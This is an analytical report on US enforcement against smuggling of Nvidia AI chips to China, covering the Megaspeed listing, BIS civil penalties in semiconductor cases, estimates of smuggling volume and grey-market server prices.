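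Commerce has not given its reasons, and the departments' joint statement did not mention the Entity List, as a law firm points out in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Critics have suggested possible reasons. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked whether efforts to approve high-end chip sales to China had affected the administration's response, according to Singh's *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens*. Cantwell pointed to the government's 25% fee on certain chips sold to China. She also asked about the $1.2 billion Nvidia stake that Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm now run by Lutnick's sons, reportedly held when he was nominated. She offered no evidence that either had influenced the case, and Lutnick's spokesperson declined to comment on her letter.

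The trade truce that probably halted other listings is a simpler explanation for part of the delay. The administration also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed is Singaporean, but listing it over suspected Chinese smuggling might still have annoyed Beijing. But the truce does not explain the delay in the summer of 2025, when BIS was still adding companies to the list.

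Commerce acted on 23 November 2026, ten days after Bessent's complaint. In between, Cantwell sent her letter and the departments published their defence. The pressure had begun on 8 November, when Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials suspect of working for China. China calls the suspicion groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk.

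The listing covers Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, among them Speedmatrix. BIS will refuse their licence applications by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024 and took the Malaysian company's whole business as collateral. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

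McGuire argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors, because BIS omitted the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* is more convincing on the most powerful chips, which the worldwide rule on advanced chips already covers. For those, the listing adds a presumption of refusal to an existing licence requirement. McGuire's objection is stronger for less powerful foreign-made chips.

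The listing may also leave a gap in Indonesia. None of the listed companies is in Indonesia, although the name PT Megaspeed International has the usual Indonesian form. The rule that would automatically extend a listing to majority-owned subsidiaries is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Cantwell's letter. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a non-American buyer in Indonesia, but it does not carry the listing's presumption of refusal.

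### Singapore's requests for help

Singapore's police were investigating whether buyers had lied about where servers were going. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but such lies could break its own law. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police suspected that some had continued to China. They needed records from the countries at either end of the route to prove a false declaration.

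Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, had already asked the United States and Malaysia for information in March 2025, in a separate fraud case over servers from Dell and Supermicro. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. In the Megaspeed case, Singaporean police and state lawyers met US authorities on 7 July 2025 and asked for help getting Supermicro to cooperate. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. In November 2026 Singapore's home ministry said it had received only "limited information or assistance".

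CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* reports that a source described officials in Washington as "not forthcoming". Supermicro disputes the claim that its cooperation was limited, saying it has worked openly with the authorities in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. It also says Megaspeed was never its customer, though Megaspeed could still have obtained Supermicro's servers through another company.

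The American agencies have not answered the complaint. The FBI did not reply to a newspaper's questions, the State Department said it had nothing to add, and the Justice Department referred to its March 2026 announcement of charges against Supermicro's co-founder, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The agencies may have stayed silent because American prosecutors were preparing a criminal case involving Supermicro while Singapore was asking for the company's records. Grand jury secrecy may have prevented prosecutors from sharing some evidence, and they may have worried about alerting suspects.

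Singapore's police decided that they did not have enough evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. On 26 February 2026 they gave her a stern warning for understating her role at Megaspeed, gave back her passport and barred her from returning to Singapore. She left that day, less than a month before Justice announced the Supermicro charges. Megaspeed says Singapore's investigation ended without action against it, but the home ministry says the police are still investigating the company and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

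On 12 and 13 November 2026, a Singaporean minister discussed the case with the deputy secretary of state in Washington. They agreed to keep talking but announced no exchange of records.

### Delays that more staff might have prevented

Understaffing could explain the slow start. Based on the public dates, BIS appears to have asked Nvidia for sales records eight months after seeing boxed chips in Malaysia, and an agent with more than 20 cases could easily take that long. The bureau also had too few officers in Asia to count hardware at 12 sites in three countries, which made Nvidia's inventory more important than it should have been.

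More agents would have made much less difference after August 2025. If Bloomberg's sources are right, agents already on the case could not contact Nvidia without Kessler's approval, and prosecutors then told BIS to stop. The Entity List delay looks even more like a decision by senior officials, because several departments had reportedly backed the listing for months, and Commerce completed it within days once the pressure became public. If Commerce had listed Megaspeed and Speedmatrix in the summer of 2025, the $787 million shipment that November would have needed a licence.

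The poor response to Singapore is harder to classify. Prosecutors need time to review evidence before sharing it, but 16 months seems too long for a backlog to explain. Some of the information would have required approval more than staff time. Singapore wanted to know what destination Supermicro had declared. For any servers that left from the United States, the government already had that information in export filings, but these are confidential, so someone would have had to approve their release.

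The lack of criminal charges is weaker evidence of either problem. The New York Times reported that the chips stayed in Malaysian data centres, where Chinese customers rented them, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that chips linked to the case had left the country. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. If the chips did stay in Malaysia, prosecutors would need to prove that a Chinese company was behind Megaspeed's purchases, or persuade a court to accept BIS's disputed reading of the old rules on remote access. They would also have to prove that any violation was wilful.

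## Fines, settlements and warnings in place of prosecution

A company that breaks the export rules is much more likely to receive a warning letter or a fine from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) than a criminal charge. In FY2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters, completed 53 administrative actions and imposed $108 million in civil penalties. The chip-design company Cadence accounted for about 88% of that amount.

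Few of the 53 actions involved a fine. Twenty-nine barred people from exporting after a criminal conviction, usually for smuggling guns or ammunition. Thirteen were temporary denial orders, ten of them renewals, mainly against Russian airlines. The remaining 11 were settlements, and ten of these included a fine.

BIS sent about 45 warning letters for every fine. In its annual report, BIS doesn't name the recipients or say what they had exported, so outsiders cannot tell how many letters concerned chips or whether any of the cases deserved a fine.

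### From disclosure to settlement

An administrative case can begin when an agent investigates a company or when a company reports itself. Suppose the Ohio distributor in the earlier example discovers during an internal review that its Malaysian buyer belongs to a company in Shenzhen. It could stop further sales, notify BIS, and have its lawyers write a full account of what it sold and who approved the sale. Agents would then check that account against export filings and emails.

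If BIS thinks a warning would be too mild, its lawyers send the company a proposed charging letter that lists each alleged violation. The company can negotiate a settlement or contest the charges before an administrative law judge. All ten companies that BIS fined in FY2025 settled. BIS usually publishes the charging letter with the settlement. The letter gives outsiders a detailed account of the case, but no judge has tested BIS's version of the facts.

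Besides a fine, a settlement may include required audits and training, or an export ban that BIS suspends as long as the company meets the settlement's terms. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials has a suspended three-year ban, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

### How BIS sets the fine

The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. The $374,474 figure is the Act's original $300,000, adjusted for inflation up to January 2025.

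The fixed sum matters most when the goods are cheap. Haas Automation, which makes machine tools, was involved in shipping $29,254 worth of parts to listed companies in Russia and China. Twice that value is less than $60,000, but the fixed sum applied to each of the 42 violations BIS counted, so the maximum penalty was about $15.7 million. Haas agreed to pay $1.5 million.

For larger sales, the maximum fine usually depends on the value of the goods. BIS's penalty guidelines then set a starting amount based mainly on whether the violation was egregious and whether the company reported it. Several recent fines were an exact fraction or multiple of the goods' value. Andritz, an industrial supplier, agreed to pay half the value of the parts it sent to Russia. Unicat, which sells chemical catalysts, agreed to pay the full value of its planned exports to Iran, and Applied Materials paid twice the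 value of its exports to China.

### The semiconductor cases

Four of the ten companies fined in FY2025 were in the semiconductor business, and they accounted for 96% of the civil penalties. BIS settled at least three more semiconductor cases in the first half of 2026.

| Company and date | What it supplied, and to whom | Value of goods | Civil fine | Fine as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
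| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | 5,697 silicon wafers to SJ Semiconductor in China | $17.1m | $0.5m | 0.03 |
| Integra Technologies, December 2024 | Transistors and related products to eight Russian users | $6.7m | $3.3m | 0.49 |
| Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, June 2025 | About 1,650 power-control parts and demonstration boards to Huawei | Not given | $4.25m | Unknown |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3m | $95.3m | 2.10 |
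| Exyte, January 2026 | Flowmeters and other equipment for a chip factory in Beijing | $2.9m | $1.5m | 0.53 |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chip-making machines to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC | $126m | $252.5m | 2.00 |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Motion sensors and similar parts, and software, to Huawei | $72.4m | $36.2m | 0.50 |

Cadence's fine could exceed twice the total value of its exports because the limit applies to each violation separately. GlobalFoundries had 74 violations but was fined only 3% of the value of the wafers involved. BIS did not explain in its summary why that fine was so low, but it did not accuse the company of knowing about the violations.

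None of the seven cases involves AI chips smuggled to China. One reason may be that civil cases take years. Applied Materials settled more than five years after its first prohibited shipment, and at that pace a case about AI chips sold in 2023 might not end until 2028.

Applied Materials legally sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment between 2016 and September 2020, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. BIS then told the company by letter that it needed a licence for certain sales to SMIC, and put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied began building machines called ion implanters in Massachusetts and finishing them in South Korea. It reasoned that finishing them in Korea made them foreign products that US rules did not cover.

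Applied had borrowed the idea of "substantial transformation" from customs law. BIS answered that the phrase does not appear in the export regulations. It also found that nearly all the parts added in Korea had come from the United States, and that the company had adopted the process solely to sell to SMIC without a licence.

Applied Materials (2026) blamed a "misunderstanding" of the rules and said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without action. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the maximum fine, so it evidently gave that explanation little weight. A prosecutor would have had a harder case, because employees who wrote their legal theory into internal checklists may have believed it. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company, according to BIS's *Applied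 Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

Bosch reported its own violations and paid proportionally much less. The German company's subsidiaries sold sensors and automotive software to Huawei for four years after the foreign direct product rule began to cover them. Bosch's compliance staff had wrongly concluded that the rule applied only to physical goods, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination*. There were also signs of something worse than confusion. When someone pointed to relevant compliance guidance, a managing director told a manager to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you".

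A fine of twice the value of the goods would have cost Bosch about $145 million, four times the $36 million it agreed to pay. The Justice Department also declined to prosecute. Disclosure probably does not explain the whole gap between the Bosch and Applied Materials penalties, since Bosch's sensors have many consumer uses and Applied sold machines for making chips. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) presented the case as an example of the benefits of disclosure.

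Exyte, a German engineering company, also paid a reduced penalty. Its Chinese affiliate had arranged for a local distributor to deliver 884 ordinary items from Chinese suppliers to a listed SMIC factory. The goods were already in China and Exyte did not transfer them itself, but BIS held it responsible for causing the transfers. Exyte reported the problem and paid $1.5 million, against a maximum of $5.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*.

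### Did penalties really rise 18-fold?

BIS says its combined civil and criminal penalties rose 18-fold, from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, although the increase between those rounded figures is about 20-fold. In November 2026 Commerce and the Justice Department described the 18-fold rise as an increase "over the Biden administration".

The increase came mostly from two defendants. BIS gives full lists of cases only for fiscal years, and the FY2025 lists show how much of the money each of them owed:

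| FY2025 total | Amount | Largest contributor | Contributor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $108.1m | Cadence, $95.3m | 88% |
| Criminal fines | $84.0m | Cadence, $78.5m | 93% |
| Forfeitures | $81.5m | John Walker, $70.2m | 86% |

Walker's case involved helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, not chips, and his convictions included aircraft fraud and money laundering.

Courts and BIS imposed all three of these large penalties between June and August 2025, so they also count towards the calendar-year total. Without them, the 2025 total is about $80 million, still five times the 2024 figure. But civil penalties, which BIS imposes itself, rose only from about $10 million to $13 million, excluding Cadence.

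Measuring from 2024 also makes the rise look larger. In 2023, under the Biden administration, Seagate Technology agreed to pay $300 million for shipping hard disk drives to Huawei, a penalty that Supply Chain Dive describes as the largest BIS has ever imposed. That fine nearly equals the civil and criminal total for 2025, so the total rose by at most 8% from 2023 to 2025.

The government may also collect less than the penalties it imposes. BIS suspended half of Cadence's civil penalty, about $47.7 million, until the company paid its criminal fine. If the suspended half never falls due, Cadence will pay about $126 million, not the $174 million included in official totals. BIS also suspended $1.5 million of Integra's $3.3 million fine.

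Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that civil penalties had already doubled from the year before, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Applied Materials' fine alone is more than twice the 2025 total. Annual totals depend heavily on whether a very large case ends that year, so they are a poor measure of how many violators BIS punishes. The large fines may still deter other companies, since every maker of chip equipment will have heard of Applied's.

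### "Knowing" violations and companies' duties

In 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized BIS for bringing too few "knowing" charges. The criticism rested partly on BIS's admission that it had never brought such a charge on the basis that a company was aware of a high probability of a violation. The admission does not cover charges based on actual knowledge, which BIS could still have brought.

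BIS has since charged companies in semiconductor cases with knowing violations. These charges account for 57 of the 61 violations in Cadence's settlement and 11 of the 15 in Alpha and Omega's. BIS charged none of the combined 168 violations by GlobalFoundries and Integra as knowing, even though Integra's products reached eight users in Russia through two distributors.

The new charges do not fully address the Senate criticism. Cadence was also convicted of criminal conspiracy, so BIS probably had evidence of what its employees knew. BIS's summary of the Alpha and Omega case says the company acted with knowledge but does not explain how BIS established this. The annual report gives no clear example of BIS punishing a company for ignoring warning signs the way the salesman in Ohio did.

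The subcommittee also found that none of the four large chipmakers it examined had a compliance programme that fully followed BIS's published advice. Its staff wanted BIS to make parts of that advice compulsory and to require regular outside reviews, like those US law requires of money-transfer businesses.

BIS replied that voluntary cooperation let it get specific changes from companies quickly when smugglers changed their methods. Records from the four companies showed that they had responded quickly to BIS's requests. But the staff thought multibillion-dollar companies should have taken some of those steps without being asked.

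Since then BIS has imposed compliance duties on individual companies after they broke the rules. Cadence must complete two internal audits, and Applied Materials must complete audits for 2026 and 2027 and certify its training. The chip rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring exporters to ask foreign data centres about their customers before a sale.

A compulsory programme would not necessarily have stopped Applied Materials. The company already had a trade-compliance group, and that group adopted the faulty legal theory (Mondaq, 2026). An outside reviewer might have questioned the theory, and so might BIS if the company had asked.

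Smaller mistakes can bring fines too. In February 2026, the thermal camera maker Teledyne FLIR agreed to pay $1 million after one affiliate failed to keep records required by a licence and another shipped cameras to an address on the Entity List. BIS had only begun listing addresses without company names in June 2024. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen, which may make it harder for companies to keep up with such changes.

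### Would higher maximum fines help?

David Peters, who runs Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the current maximum fine was too low to deter violators. He pointed out that illegal exports of military goods can bring a fine of up to $1.2 million per violation, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*.

The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise BIS's fixed maximum penalty to the same $1.2 million, and the alternative maximum from twice to four times the value of the transaction. Representative Keith Self introduced it in the House in November 2025. Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim followed with a Senate version, which has been in committee since 24 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would apply only to violations committed after it becomes law.

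The bill would raise the maximum penalty for the Ohio distributor's $12 million sale from $24 million to $48 million. For a seller who made a 25% profit and thought only about money, the current maximum would outweigh the profit only if the chance of being caught were more than one in eight. Under the bill, a chance of more than one in 16 would be enough. This could matter because most violations probably go undetected.

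But a higher limit on fines has its full effect only if BIS imposes fines close to it. In the six semiconductor cases where the value of the goods is known, BIS fined only Cadence and Applied Materials about twice that value. In the other four, the fines were roughly half the value or less, and BIS could already have imposed larger ones.

Larger fines could also discourage companies from reporting themselves. BIS raised a related concern in 2024, telling the Senate subcommittee that closer scrutiny might make chipmakers less cooperative. *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*, an announcement from Senator John Kennedy's office, does not discuss how larger fines would affect self-reporting.

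The effect would depend largely on the discount for confessing. Suppose a company has illegally sold $10 million of equipment, and BIS would fine it $20 million if agents discovered the sale but $10 million if it confessed. Counting only the fines, the company should confess if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 50%. If the bill doubled both fines, that threshold would stay the same, though some managers might gamble rather than volunteer for a $20 million fine. If BIS kept the fine for confessing at $10 million, the threshold would fall to 25%, and more companies would have reason to come forward.

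Disclosure also offers protection from prosecution, and the bill would not change that. The Justice Department's revised policy now effectively guarantees this protection to companies that meet its conditions, unless there are aggravating circumstances, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First Declination* (2026). A company worried about criminal charges may care more about this protection than about the size of a civil fine.

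A separate bill would give BIS ten years instead of five to bring a case, and Peters supports the change, according to Torres Trade Law. Congress Docket's *H.R. 8202* (2026) shows that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner have proposed a Senate version. A company that hid a violation would then have to worry about informants and former employees for twice as long, so it would have more reason to confess even if fines stayed the same.

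## How enforcement compares with the scale of smuggling

According to the most detailed public estimate, the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The shipments that prosecutors specifically describe in US charges come to about 6% of that estimate's middle value. The share could be as high as 23% if every server in the Super Micro case reached China. Publicly known seizures come to well under 1%.

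That estimate is in H100-equivalents. A simple count would treat an old A100 and a new B200 as equal, so researchers divide each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An A100 is about 0.3 H100-equivalents, and a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is about 2.5. The measure ignores memory and networking, which also affect how fast a chip can train or run a model.

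### The CNAS estimate for 2024

The CNAS estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips covers 2024 alone. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) first drew on press investigations and searched three Chinese websites, where they found 132 listings for banned chips. They then modelled two routes into China.

On the first route, small vendors buy chips through shell companies abroad. Reporters had found about 70 of these vendors, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. A Monte Carlo simulation draws random values from these ranges many times and records the totals. Middle values of about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month would give roughly 118,000 chips a year.

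On the second route, smugglers set up cloud companies as fronts. The model allows for one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20% chance that they used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. Their estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

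The estimate depends heavily on a few large deals. Press reports suggested that an average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the model's range. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000. Grunewald and Fist made a higher estimate because reporters had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear of big orders, and that their model concentrates on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail.

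### Epoch AI's estimate to the end of 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

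Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Super Micro accounts for half of these and Megaspeed for nearly 40%. Because the evidence is uncertain, Epoch counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that seemed to be missing.

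Taking the middle of both ranges leaves about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that roughly 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which reduces the figure to about 153,000. It also assumes that outsiders have noticed about a quarter of all smuggling, which brings the total to about 610,000, not far from the full simulation's median of 530,000.

The estimate depends far more on the assumed detection rate than on anything else. If outsiders had noticed only 10% of the smuggling, the same calculation would give 1.5 million, and if they had noticed 80%, it would give 190,000. Those two figures span almost the entire range Epoch AI reports for this method. The group based its guess at the detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives 80% as the top of the plausible range, but a footnote gives 60%.

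The second estimate is based on sales inside China, using the CNAS figures for vendors in 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025. It allows for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The median estimate is 700,000.

Combining the CNAS figure for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025 gives 452,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS work and Epoch AI borrowed part of it.

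Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the prosecutions, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may not reflect smuggling, because two customs services can value or classify the same goods differently. Smugglers also used other routes, which these figures exclude.

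### Objections to the estimates

In May 2025, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and did not estimate the scale of the smuggling.

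Nvidia also makes a practical objection. In late 2025 a spokesman argued that data centres are too large and complex to build easily from smuggled parts, and that Nvidia does not repair restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). In March 2026 the company called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and enforcement "rigorous and effective" (Associated Press, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Lack of support must make smuggled servers less useful, but buyers still pay far more for them than American customers do.

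No government estimate of the scale of smuggling has surfaced, nor has any official rebuttal of the researchers' estimates. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, the US attorney in Manhattan said that such schemes generate "billions of dollars in ill-gotten gains", according to the Justice Department. That is compatible with the researchers' figures.

One possible objection is that nobody has documented most of these chips individually. Grunewald and Fist reply that few people are in a position to do so. Exporters have little legal reason to find out who ends up with their chips, BIS has few officers in Asia, and researchers who collect evidence inside China risk retaliation. These obstacles explain why the evidence is thin, but they don't show how much smuggling has gone undocumented.

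The Megaspeed figure may be too high, because Nvidia says it later found the missing hardware in other warehouses. Without Megaspeed, the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 to about 430,000. However, Bloomberg has reported that two Chinese companies installed restricted Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The Super Micro figure, the largest input, looks better supported than it did when Epoch AI published in April 2026, because one of the defendants has since pleaded guilty.

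### The share of smuggled chips named in charges

The prosecutions have to be converted to a common unit before they can be compared with these estimates, because some charging documents give a number of chips and others only a dollar value. Greg Lui's $7.6 million order for 27 servers, each with eight H100s, comes to about $35,200 per chip. For Super Micro, Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion of servers to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or $17,700 per H100-equivalent. This figure is lower because about half the chips were B200s, which provide more computing power per dollar.

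| Case | Chips or value counted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | 1,600 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | 1,776 |
| Florida case | 400 A100s | 126 |
| Greg Lui | $300 million of servers | 8,500 |
| Super Micro | $510 million of servers | 28,800 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Nothing supplied | 0 |
| **Total** | | **About 41,000** |

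All the shipments counted here allegedly took place before 2026, within the period Epoch AI covers. The Gatekeeper figure leaves out attempted exports and counts the operation once, although prosecutors charged its defendants separately. Including all of the roughly 7,000 chips in that case would raise the share of the middle estimate by less than one percentage point. The table also excludes foreign prosecutions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes one such case, a Taiwanese indictment alleging that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

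Super Micro dominates the total, and the $510 million covers only a few weeks of that scheme. The indictment says that "most of the servers" the Southeast Asian buyer ordered went to China, which would mean more than half of the $2.5 billion if the servers were similar in price. The result therefore depends on how much of the case one counts:

| Super Micro servers counted | Total in all cases | Share of low estimate (290,000) | Share of middle estimate (660,000) | Share of high estimate (1.6 million) |
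|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 4% | 2% | 0.8% |
| $510 million | 41,000 | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| Half of $2.5 billion | 82,500 | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| All $2.5 billion | 153,000 | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The share of the middle estimate would have been below 2% before March 2026, when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. That one indictment could raise it to 23%. A year-on-year change in this share would depend more on whether prosecutors had just finished a very large case than on how many smugglers they were catching.

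The calculation is also partly circular. Epoch AI made its estimate by scaling up known cases, including most of these, using an assumed detection rate, so dividing the cases by that estimate partly recovers the assumed rate. The 53% is especially doubtful because it uses the largest possible size for the Super Micro case but divides by an estimate that is more plausible if the case was smaller.

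These figures don't measure the share of smuggled chips that officials stopped. The Super Micro servers in the $510 million figure had allegedly reached China about ten months before the charges. If the roughly $50 million seized in Gatekeeper had all been H100s at Lui's price, that would be about 1,400 chips, or 0.2% of the middle estimate. The two shipments stopped in the Florida case would add little, though BIS may have seized other AI chips without announcing it.

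Refusing the Zheng order may have kept more chips out of China than all the announced seizures. Its 600 restricted servers would have held about 4,800 chips, at eight per server. Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement about the order, according to the complaint as reported by The Daily Signal. But the buyers could have tried another supplier, so the refusal may only have delayed them.

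### What a smuggler stands to gain

Suppose a broker buys ten B300 servers for $1 million each, including shipping and bribes, and can sell them in China for $3 million each. If the plan works, he makes $20 million. If officials catch the shipment, he loses the $10 million he paid. If he is also within reach of BIS, he could face a civil fine of $20 million, twice what the servers cost. His expected gain is:

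(chance of success × $20 million) − (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

| Chance of being caught | Expected gain if he loses only the servers | Expected gain if he also pays the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18.5 million | $17.5 million |
| 10% | $17 million | $15 million |
| 25% | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 40% | $8 million | $0 |
| 50% | $5 million | −$5 million |
| 75% | −$2.5 million | −$17.5 million |

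A broker who never pays the fine breaks even when officials catch two in three shipments, and one who pays it breaks even at 40%. At the prices of late 2025, when the same server cost about $500,000 in the United States and $589,000 in China, the thresholds would have been about 15% without the fine and 6% with it. Scarcity in China therefore weakens deterrence, because it increases the profit on each server that gets through.

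The risk of being caught adds up over repeated shipments. A smuggler with a 10% chance of being caught on each shipment has a 65% chance of being caught at least once in ten shipments. Epoch AI points out that one arrest can also expose earlier deals, and courts can then confiscate the proceeds.

The table does not include prison sentences, which may deter an executive in California more than any fine. They do much less to deter a broker in Shenzhen, because selling these chips is legal in China and he never has to travel to the United States.

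Smugglers can also outspend the people looking for them. Grunewald and Fist estimated the profits from three reported cases in 2024 at about $140 million, compared with the $55 million BIS had for export enforcement. Export Enforcement's budget has since grown to $122 million for FY2026, but the profit from 61 smuggled servers would match that at $2 million per server.

### Has enforcement changed black-market prices?

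Grunewald and Fist interpreted press reports as showing that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024. By July 2025, a server with eight B200s sold in China for $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% more than in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Prices rose most steeply in 2026, after the largest prosecution.

In April 2026, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, put the Chinese price of a server with eight B300 chips at about 7 million yuan ($1 million), up from 4 million in late 2025. The American price had risen by only about 10%. Four industry sources said that Chinese prices had climbed since early in the year and then jumped when the grey market came under pressure. They linked the server shortage to the Super Micro charges. This is the best evidence that a prosecution affected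 the market, although the sources also cited strong demand from Chinese technology companies.

By June the price had passed 8 million yuan, according to Financial Times figures cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Even servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). But Chinese customs had also blocked chips that buyers could have imported legally, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, so Beijing caused part of the shortage.

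The latest increase took the price of a B300 server to about 22 million yuan ($3 million), from 15 million a few months earlier. That figure comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a repost that cites resellers interviewed by the South China Morning Post. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia asked its partners to stop server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Both steps could raise prices without any arrests. Some of the quoted prices may also be unreliable, because people in the trade told reporters that many online sellers are middlemen or scammers.

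A higher price could mean that fewer chips are arriving, or that more buyers are competing for a supply that is still growing. Rental prices help to distinguish between the two. Since mid-November the cost of renting B300s in China has risen by nearly 10%, according to one reseller, while an American tracker shows a fall of about 7% since October, Freedom Bunker reports. Rising worldwide demand would not explain that difference, but it could come from a shortage specific to China or from Chinese customers who have lost access to foreign data centres and now need computing power at home.

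There is even less direct evidence on volumes. A Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had "long been out of stock", and a trader quoted by Hindustan Times predicted supplies would run out within two or three months. Yet a Washington Post reporter who asked around in a Shenzhen electronics market in November quickly got a price quote for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

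Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Most of the AI chip charges came after that, and there appears to be no comparable estimate for 2026. Comparing Malaysian and Chinese trade records again, using 2026 data, could show whether smuggling has fallen.

Higher prices reduce how many chips a Chinese AI company can buy with a given budget, even if smugglers are moving as many as before. A company with $30 million could have bought about 50 smuggled B300 servers in late 2025, but could buy only ten at the prices now quoted.
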